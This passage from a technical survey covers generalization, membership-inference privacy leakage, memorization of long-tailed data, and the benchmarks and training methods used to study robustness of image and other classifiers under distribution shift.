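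Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and B. The attacker looks up the model's loss on the record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. On average, the attacker gives this answer for a share of members equal to the training loss divided by B, and for a share of non-members equal to the loss on unseen data divided by B. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these shares:

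advantage = generalization gap / B.

For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The attacker then answers "member" whenever the model is right. If the model has 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on unseen data, the attacker has an advantage of 0.2 and guesses correctly 60% of the time. The attack proves that the model leaks, but its false-positive rate is 80%, so it can't identify any member with confidence.

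The relation also connects differential privacy to generalization. When δ is 0, the two limits on attacks together imply that an attacker's advantage is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Averaged over training sets, a classifier trained with an ε of 0.1 for replacing one record is therefore at most about 5 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on unseen data.

But a small generalization gap doesn't guarantee privacy. Yeom and colleagues proved this by constructing a sabotaged training algorithm that shares secret keys with an attacker. For each training record, the algorithm uses the keys to generate a random-looking input and label, and makes the model return that label for that input. The attacker can generate the same pair from a suspected member and check whether the model returns the label. With two possible labels and ten keys, a non-member passes all ten checks by chance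 about once in a thousand attempts. Ordinary inputs almost never coincide with the secret ones, so the generalization gap hardly changes. Yeom and colleagues also trained real image classifiers in a similar way, with little loss of accuracy.

Honest developers don't plant such signals, but their models can still leak seriously even when the average accuracy gap is small. If a model memorizes one outlier in a thousand and treats all other records alike, its accuracy gap is at most 0.1 percentage points, yet the outlier may be easy to detect. Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the model is. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, leaked membership despite a small accuracy gap. The ratio of test loss to training loss was strongly related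 to the attack's success, and standard measures against overfitting weakened the attack considerably.

### Why accurate models may have to memorize

Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accuracy sometimes depends on memorization, so reducing overfitting to limit privacy leakage can also reduce accuracy. He measures how much a model has memorized a training label by the difference between its probability of predicting the label correctly after training on the full dataset and after training without that record. Averaged over all records, this difference almost exactly equals the generalization gap.

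His argument concerns data with a long tail, where many rare kinds of record together make up a substantial share of the total. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species in different poses and settings, and some combinations appear only once in a training set of n pictures. Such a combination may have a true frequency of around 1/n, and then memorizing its label will help with similar pictures later. It may also be an outlier that will almost never recur, and then memorizing it is useless. An algorithm can't tell which from one example, so if it ignores all apparent outliers, it also loses the useful examples.

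Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off records the model gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind of record that has appeared exactly once. His numerical example has 50,000 training records and 50,000 kinds of record, with the i-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training records are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit the one-off records does about 7 percentage points worse.

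The result depends on several assumptions:

- The algorithm doesn't know in advance how common each kind of record is. If it did, it could ignore the true outliers at almost no cost.
- The other training data don't reveal the labels of the rare records. Otherwise the model could get them right without memorizing them.
- Learning one record's label changes the model's predictions for similar records. Feldman proves this for some simple classifiers and argues that neural networks probably behave in the same way.
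- A substantial share of the data comes from kinds with a frequency near 1/n. If there are only common kinds and extremely rare ones, memorization brings almost no benefit.

If some labels are wrong but the observed label of a rare record is still more likely to be correct than any other, the best algorithm memorizes some errors too. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that such theories treat unusual but valid examples and noise alike, although the two affect fairness and privacy differently. Developers can act on that distinction only with further evidence, such as a second opinion on the label.

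Feldman found some direct evidence for the theory in later work with Chiyuan Zhang, where removing memorized examples from standard image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

Differential privacy limits this kind of memorization. If a rare record's label could equally be any of ten classes, an (ε, δ)-differentially private model predicts it correctly with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. At an ε of 1 this is about 27%, so the model must get most such records wrong. Above an ε of about 2.3, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer implies any loss of accuracy. Accuracy losses measured at an ε of 8 on ten-class problems must therefore have other causes, such as the noise and clipping in DP-SGD.

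The loss of accuracy also differs between groups. Feldman considers two equally varied groups, one with 50,000 training records and the other with 10,000. Limiting memorization to one half, as an ε of about 1.8 would do in this ten-class example, adds 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error and 3.5 to the smaller group's. More data from the smaller group would reduce the difference, because fewer of its records would be the only example of their kind.

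All this concerns memorizing labels, which a model can do without storing the rest of the record. But Feldman notes that Brown and colleagues later found tasks for which near-optimal accuracy requires memorizing information about entire records.

### What a privacy proof covers

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm as written down, and the software may differ from it. Abadi and colleagues' proof assumes that each batch is an independent random sample, but for efficiency their code shuffled the data and cut it into batches. A programmer who clips the average gradient instead of each example's gradient would lose the guarantee, and the model might show no sign of it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privacy hazards" for common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. NIST, which published the guidelines,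 gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. A proof with a positive ε can't support that promise because it only limits how much the attacker's odds improve.

The limit on attacks also comes from comparing two datasets that differ in only one record, but real records often depend on one another. If twenty people quote the same private message, removing one copy leaves nineteen, so hiding the message requires a guarantee that covers all twenty copies together. Relatives' genetic data can also reveal something about a person whose own record is well hidden or was never collected. The definition still holds in these cases, but protecting one record is not the same as protecting the fact that the person wants to keep secret.

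Differential privacy also does not prevent a model from learning facts about the population. Yeom and colleagues discuss an attack that uses a medical model to infer a patient's genotype from the rest of their record. If the model has learned a real link between genotype and treatment, the attack works equally well on patients who were never in the training data. They therefore count only the attacker's extra success on patients in the training data as leakage. A patient whose genotype an insurer has correctly guessed may still object, but withholding their record from the training set would not have prevented the guess.

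## Comparing many models on new test sets

Researchers can't determine from theory how much accuracy real models lose on real data, so they measure the loss by running many trained models on new labelled test sets and comparing the results with the original scores. They have mostly done this with image classifiers, because hundreds are public and most were trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes.

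### Damaging the old test set

The easiest way to make a new test set is to corrupt the images in an existing one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which is made from the 50,000 validation images that researchers use as ImageNet's test set. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The labels remain correct, and researchers know exactly what has changed. But a model that performs well on images with artificial fog may still fail on photos from a different camera or country.

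### Collecting the test set again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the process that had produced the original ones. For ImageNet, they gathered photos from Flickr with upload dates similar to those of the originals. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 photos and asked them to select those that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who select a photo is its selection frequency. They then sampled ten photos per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images, and removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photos, and the new CIFAR-10 test set has about 2,000.

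Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Dataset | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features (an older method) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

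The ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the drop in accuracy, that years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the original scores. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less than older ones. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test set corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on ImageNetV2. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that causes the same drop in every model's accuracy.

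They suspected that the new photos were slightly harder, so they built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool to measure how photo selection affects accuracy. With photos that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the ten most-selected photos per class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. Yet selection didn't seem to explain the drop on ImageNetV2, because workers had selected its photos slightly more often on average (73%) than the original's (71%).

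*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this match was misleading. Only about ten workers had rated each photo, and the Flickr pool contained many poor photos, so some photos received high ratings by chance. The paper compares this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and choosing those that land heads every time to match coins that always land heads. The chosen fair coins will land heads only half the time afterwards.

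When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new ratings per photo, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained. The raw data from the first study support their account. Repeating the matching with five ratings per photo instead of ten, which makes the ratings noisier, increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

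Another possible cause is that many photos show several objects. A photo of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse, but ImageNet accepts only one label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared 315 models in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They counted more than one valid label for 48% of ImageNetV2 photos and 16% of the originals. When they accepted any valid label, the accuracy drops shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

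However, the labels for the two sets came from different projects. An earlier study by Shankar and colleagues checked 1,000 photos from each set and found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%. If the labellers of ImageNetV2 accepted more labels per photo, that alone would narrow the gap. Workers may also hesitate over a photo with several objects, so this explanation may overlap with the previous one, and the two corrections can't simply be added. At least some of the apparent loss of robustness came from how people chose and labelled the photos.

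### Separating robustness from accuracy

Since better ImageNet models usually do better on new test sets too, a higher score on a new set doesn't prove that a model is more robust. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore compared each model with others of similar accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most of these conditions were corruptions or adversarial attacks, but they included seven natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2, video frames, and ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes.

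They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the new accuracy that an ordinary model with the same original accuracy would be expected to have. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)) and fitted a straight line to 78 models with no special training for robustness and no extra data.

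Two of the models Taori and colleagues tested have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.13%, and ResNet-152, a deeper network, scores 76.18% after training on a larger version of ImageNet with 11,000 classes. The line predicts about 64% on ImageNetV2 for both. ResNet-50 falls 0.77 points short of its prediction, so its ρ is −0.77, while ResNet-152 exceeds its prediction by 2.09 points. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, since a ResNet-152 with ordinary training has a ρ of only 0.27.

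Robustness to synthetic changes carried over poorly to natural ones. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. One network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point when the saturation of the test images changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

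A positive ρ isn't enough to make a training method useful, because the method may lower accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change a method makes in acc₂. In one of their video tests, acc₁ is accuracy on reference frames from the videos, and acc₂ is accuracy on the worst frame near each one. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average ρ of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50 versions among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on it than the original network. The models looked robust only because their accuracy on the reference frames was also low.

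More varied training data was the main exception to these disappointing results, although the gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, one network trained on 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 that the line predicted, but another trained on the same images had a ρ of −0.23. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, extra data raised ρ by as much as 29 points. Taori and colleagues warned that the extra data might have contained renditions too.

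The way researchers select a test set can also distort comparisons. ImageNet-A contains only photos that ResNet-50 models had misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 do little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of this gain reflects how the researchers chose the photos.

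Selecting photos that models get wrong can also give a test set many labelling errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images. Of the images that all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the full set. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the images that all 66 got wrong were mislabelled. Human checks can prevent this problem. People reviewed the photos selected for ImageNet-A, and an annotator in Guo's study judged only 10% of its labels to be wrong.

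### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this regularity extends beyond ImageNet. They compared many models on data including new versions of CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photos. Accuracy on the new data usually rose with accuracy on the original data along a nearly straight line. The same line often fitted models with different designs, training times and amounts of training data.

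The line is straightest after a change of axes. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, but going from 50% to 51% barely changes it, so a percentage point isn't a constant unit of progress. The probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, stretches the ends of the scale to allow for this. It converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it. The relation is then

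Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v.

If u is 1 and v is −0.5, models with original accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% will score about 31%, 69% and 94% on the new test set. The more accurate models lose fewer points, but all three are on the same line, so their effective robustness is zero.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each classifier has a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t). If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). When two test sets differ only in the mean or variance of difficulty, all the classifiers fall on the same line. They present the model only as an illustration. It assumes the same kind of skill helps on both test sets, which is false if a classifier improves by using a spurious feature.

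Miller and colleagues had already found that the correlation was weak for some corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the test images come from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher accuracy on the original source did worse on the new one. In such cases, a developer who chose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy would be choosing one of the worst for the new source. They argue that earlier studies could miss these cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

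Even a strong positive line can hide this problem. Suppose a new test set is 80% ordinary images and 20% images in which a familiar background is misleading. An older model gets 80% of the ordinary images and 50% of the misleading ones right, for an overall accuracy of 74%. A newer model gets 90% and 40% right, for an overall accuracy of 80%. The newer model looks more accurate under shift, although it depends more on backgrounds.

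In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for subsets of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They found large subsets of this kind in several widely used benchmarks, sometimes more than half of the test set. A search like this can produce a negative trend from noise alone, but noise is a less likely explanation here because the subsets were large and their images had recognisable features in common. The line therefore describes an average over a test set and may not hold for the images that matter most to a particular user.

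### What CLIP changed

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image model whose results lie far above the line. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels.

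The table compares CLIP with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Adapting CLIP to ImageNet removed some of this advantage. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 9 percentage points, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly.

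CLIP differed from earlier models in its data, its use of language and its training objective, so it was unclear which of these explained its success. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated them in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photos and trained models on the photos and captions in the same way as CLIP. These models were no more robust than models trained on the ordinary labels. Models trained on a large collection of web photos were about as robust without captions as with them. This is strong evidence that the images mattered more than the language, although captions made it possible to use hundreds of millions of images without paying anyone to label them.

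In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six collections of captioned images. Each collection improved robustness to different shifts, and models trained on a mix of collections tended to be less robust than models trained on the best one alone.

The training images may also have resembled the test sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the web images closest to the test sets, leaving only images that were no more similar to them than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some test sets but were still much more robust than ImageNet models. In a later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the same group trained CLIP only on natural photos, and its accuracy on renditions,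 such as paintings and sketches, fell sharply. Training on other renditions therefore explains a good deal of CLIP's robustness, while near-copies of the test images explain little.

A painting may therefore not be out of distribution for CLIP. This is also a problem for effective robustness, which uses ImageNet accuracy as the baseline even for models trained on other data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models using test sets from each of their training sources, and much of the advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared. CLIP is still far more accurate on many new test sets, but that doesn't mean it has learned to generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image.

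### Predicting accuracy without labels

Measuring accuracy on a new source requires labels, which developers often don't have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) proposed a way to predict accuracy without labels from the new source. Two models agree on an image if they give the same answer, whether or not it is right. When the accuracies of neural networks followed a line, the rates of agreement between pairs of networks usually followed nearly the same line. A developer can therefore find u and v from agreement on unlabelled images, then use them to predict a model's accuracy on the new source from its original accuracy. Other methods use the model's confidence. One sets a confidence threshold using labelled images from the old source, then estimates accuracy as the share of new images above that threshold.

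*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions, where earlier studies had usually tested them, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

Strong spurious correlations make accuracy especially difficult to estimate without labels. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets in ODP-Bench, most waterbirds in the training data appear against water and most landbirds against land. Two networks that rely on the background will both confidently call a landbird over water a waterbird, so their confidence and agreement suggest high accuracy even though they are wrong. Unlabelled images alone can't reveal this error.

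Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, rank models without using any data from the new source. Their score compares a model's outputs on pairs of images from the old source:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference for matching pairs) / (average squared difference for random pairs).

Matching pairs show the same class or come from the same patient, while random pairs come from different classes or patients. A high score means the model gives similar outputs for similar subjects, even when the photos differ in other ways. For 27 ImageNet models, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.984 with the ranking by accuracy on ObjectNet. ImageNet accuracy explains part of this correlation, but it remained high after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for ImageNet accuracy.

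The results for chest X-rays were less impressive. Across 44 models, the score had rank correlations of about 0.85 with performance on three outside datasets, but the models' performance on the original data predicted those results about as well. On a fourth dataset, which covers only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31. It rose to 0.66 when Mahbub and Biswas calculated the score for pneumonia alone. They acknowledge that the method can fail if the relation between images and labels changes. A spurious feature shared by matching pairs could also inflate the score. If nearly all cow photos show grass, a model that detects grass will give similar outputs for pairs of cows and get a high score.

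STAMP also doesn't predict a model's accuracy. It may help a developer choose between candidates, but it can't show that any of them is accurate enough to use.

### Satellites, vehicles and robots

Researchers now use similar designs for other kinds of data. In the WILDS satellite data, the test images are from later years than the training images. Miller and colleagues found that, across models, accuracy on the later images was linearly related to accuracy on images from the earlier period. A single average is a poor guide here too, because Koh and colleagues reported a large difference in accuracy between the Americas and Africa.

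*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) creates shifts by dividing existing data differently. It uses about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, in which a model must predict where road users will go next. One division holds out the scenes most relevant to safety, and another holds out unusual road layouts. A third holds out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, meaning those that don't affect the Waymo vehicle's behaviour, and then removes these road users. Ideally, removing them would not change predictions for the Waymo vehicle.

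With a random division, the error in the predicted final position was about the same on training-source scenes and test scenes. In the background test, this error rose by 21% to 27% for the four main models, but their ranking by it stayed the same. Navarro and colleagues score each model's quality against a simple baseline and its stability against its own results on the random division. Wayformer scored highest for quality but was less stable than MTR.

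These scores average several measures, so a gain in one can partly offset a loss in another. For three of the four models, the rate of predicted collisions fell by more than a third in the background test. This drop raises the models' scores, even though it probably occurs because the altered scenes have fewer road users to hit.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot control models on altered versions of simulated tabletop tasks. Its 22 static shifts change something before the robot starts, such as the camera angle or the position of an object, and its 20 runtime shifts change something while the robot is working. Researchers design each change, so these tests are more like ImageNet-C than a new test set from the real world. The models had success rates of 64% to 99% on the original versions of eight tasks. Static shifts lowered these rates by 25 to 42 percentage points, and runtime shifts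 lowered them by 17 to 33.

The two weakest models on the original tasks remained the weakest under both kinds of shift, but the order of the others often changed. FastWAM did better than π0.5 on the original tasks, succeeding 97.8% of the time against 93.3%, but π0.5 did better under runtime shifts, with 73.8% against 70.1%. A model's success rate under one kind of shift also did not reliably predict its success rate under the other. LingBot-VA, the best model on the original tasks, succeeded only 6.3% of the time when the camera changed before the task began, but 60.8% of the time when it changed partway through.

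## Testing training methods meant to withstand shift

The models in these comparisons differ in design, data and training, so when one is robust, researchers can rarely tell which difference made it so. To test a training method, they keep the training data and network the same, change only the method, and measure accuracy on data from a source not used in training.

### The test beds

Each WILDS dataset has fixed training and test sources. In Camelyon17, for example, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that use domain labels. The table includes two of these methods, IRM and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Group DRO minimises the loss on the group where that loss is highest.

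| Dataset and shift | Measure | Without shift | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | F1 score | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| PovertyMap, new countries | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| FMoW, later years | Worst region's accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon, new users | 10th-percentile user's accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
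| CivilComments, demographic groups | Worst group's accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods helped on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, but neither helped on the other five datasets. Small differences on Camelyon17 are weak evidence of a real effect, because repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

As with ImageNetV2, a drop in accuracy may occur partly because the new data are harder. In the WILDS wheat dataset, the training photos come from Europe and the test photos from North America, and wheat heads are harder to pick out in dense fields. Koh and colleagues therefore also trained a model on a mixture of both regions. It scored 63.3% on the test region, compared with 49.6% for the model trained on Europe alone, so the shift itself lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

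*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) divided its data by date. A classifier that learned to tell gender from American yearbook photos taken before 1970 was 98.0% accurate on held-out photos from those years and 79.5% accurate on later ones. On the other five tasks, which include predicting deaths in hospital and sorting news headlines, performance fell by 4 to 18 points. None of the 12 alternatives to ordinary training was consistently better. Averaging the weights from different points in training raised accuracy on the later yearbook photos to 84.3%, but lowered the AUC for predicting hospital deaths from 72.9% to 69.5%.

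### Why the selection rule matters

Developers of specialised methods had often reported gains over ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that some of these gains came from uneven tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced their test bed, DomainBed, which contained seven image datasets. They compared nine methods, giving each the same network, data and number of tuning attempts. In each experiment, they held out one domain, such as cartoons, and trained on the rest. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

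Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains. The best specialised method, CORAL, scored 67.2%, and the worst scored 65.5%. CORAL matches the averages and correlations of a network's features across domains. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets that the researchers checked. They credit a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and they note that rival methods might also improve with these changes. The average understates the differences between methods because all nine scored about 52% on one dataset and 98% on another.

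Colored MNIST, the dataset with the 52% scores, shows why the result depends on how researchers choose among trained models. It contains handwritten digits tinted so that colour predicts the label, but one of its three domains reverses the relation. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. When the reversed domain is hidden, a model that uses only colour is about 85% accurate on validation data from the training domains and 10% accurate on the hidden domain. A developer who picks the model with the best validation accuracy will pick the colour model, even if the training method also produced a good shape model.

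Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for model selection. When they used validation data from the training domains, invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they held out each training domain in turn, IRM scored 36.3% and ordinary training 34.2%. When they used labelled data from the target domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A researcher could therefore report a large gain from IRM or none, depending on the selection rule. These methods are meant for problems where labels from the target domain are unavailable, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without its own selection rule is incomplete.

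As a compromise, WILDS provides a validation set from a source that is in neither the training nor the test data, such as another group of cameras. This works to the extent that the shift from training to validation data resembles the shift from training to test data.

### Training for the worst group

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

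where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average training loss on group g. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photos pasted onto new backgrounds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A model that gets all 56 wrong adds just 1.2 percentage points to its average training error, but its worst-group error is 100%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that switching to the worst-group objective can have no effect on a large network. Such a network can fit every training record almost perfectly. Ordinary training then brings the loss close to zero in every group, which already satisfies the worst-group objective. They tested both objectives on recognising blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which few of the blond people are men. Networks trained with either objective were nearly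 100% accurate on every training group, but only 41.1% accurate on the worst group in the test set.

The remedy is strong regularisation, which restricts the network so that it cannot fit the training data perfectly. The network then has to trade one group's errors against another's, and the training objective determines how. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, while ordinary training fell to 25.0%. Ordinary training reached 41.1% without early stopping, and group DRO's gain over this fairer baseline is 47 points. Group DRO's average accuracy was 91.8%, about 3 points lower than with ordinary training.

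Small groups also tend to have larger generalization gaps. With group DRO and strong regularization on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes, so that training gives more weight to small groups.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training record. It also depends on the test groups being mixtures of the training groups, which may explain why it did well on CivilComments but did worse than ordinary training when tested on new cameras.

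### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on backgrounds also learn to recognise the birds. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

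Deep feature reweighting trains a network in the ordinary way, then discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, close to group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set, and fitting the new layer takes minutes.

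Retraining only the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this when a very simple cue predicted the label perfectly and the stable feature was much more complex, as in images that pair a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photo of a car or truck. The gain was also small on ImageNet-R, whose images differ from ordinary photos in more than their backgrounds. Without group labels, the developer can balance only the classes. In a later test on Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 31.6%, slightly below ordinary training.

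### Altering the training data

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its images, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as "feature removal". For example, changing the colours at random while keeping the labels the same stops colour from helping to predict the label. The method requires no group labels or target data, but the developer has to guess which features are spurious. Randomly changing colours would harm a model meant to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

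*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard augmentation schemes. On datasets with controlled shifts, a small network trained from scratch averaged 62.4% without augmentation and 71.5% with the best scheme. On three datasets with real shifts (Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW), the same network averaged 53.9% without augmentation and between 48.8% and 52.2% with it. When the network was first trained on ImageNet, augmentation raised the average on the real shifts from 61.6% to as much as 70.3%. The paper concludes that augmentation works best on both synthetic and real data, but on real data it helped this network only after pretraining.

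### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. AdaBN, one of the simplest versions, recalculates the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal signals. If every photo from a new camera is dark, this can remove much of the difference from the training photos. Another method, Tent, adjusts some of the weights to make the model's predictions more confident. Neither method needs group labels or target labels.

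Most of the evidence comes from artificial corruptions. *Learning to Generate Gradients for Test-Time Adaptation via Test-Time Training Layers* (2024) reports that a new method reached 71.3% accuracy on the most severe version of ImageNet-C, compared with 68.2% for the previous best method. Tent scored about 10 points lower than the new method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that studies often tune their settings on the test data, which is the same problem as choosing a model with labels from the hidden domain. This matters here because the methods are sensitive to those settings, according to an earlier benchmark described in *BoTTA* (2025).

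Adaptation can also go wrong when inputs arrive in an unrepresentative order. If a herd of deer passes a camera and fills a whole batch, recalculating the averages may remove the signals that distinguish deer from other animals. *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests such cases in 36 scenarios, with classes and domains that are unbalanced, clustered in time or gradually changing. Making predictions more confident also doesn't help if the model is already confident for the wrong reason, such as the background.

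Speed is another constraint. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates nine methods under time limits, on hardware where an unadapted model takes about 39 milliseconds per batch. Six of the nine compute gradients, which adds work to every batch. In earlier real-time tests that *BoTTA* cites, two relatively simple methods, AdaBN and SHOT, did better than more complex ones.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

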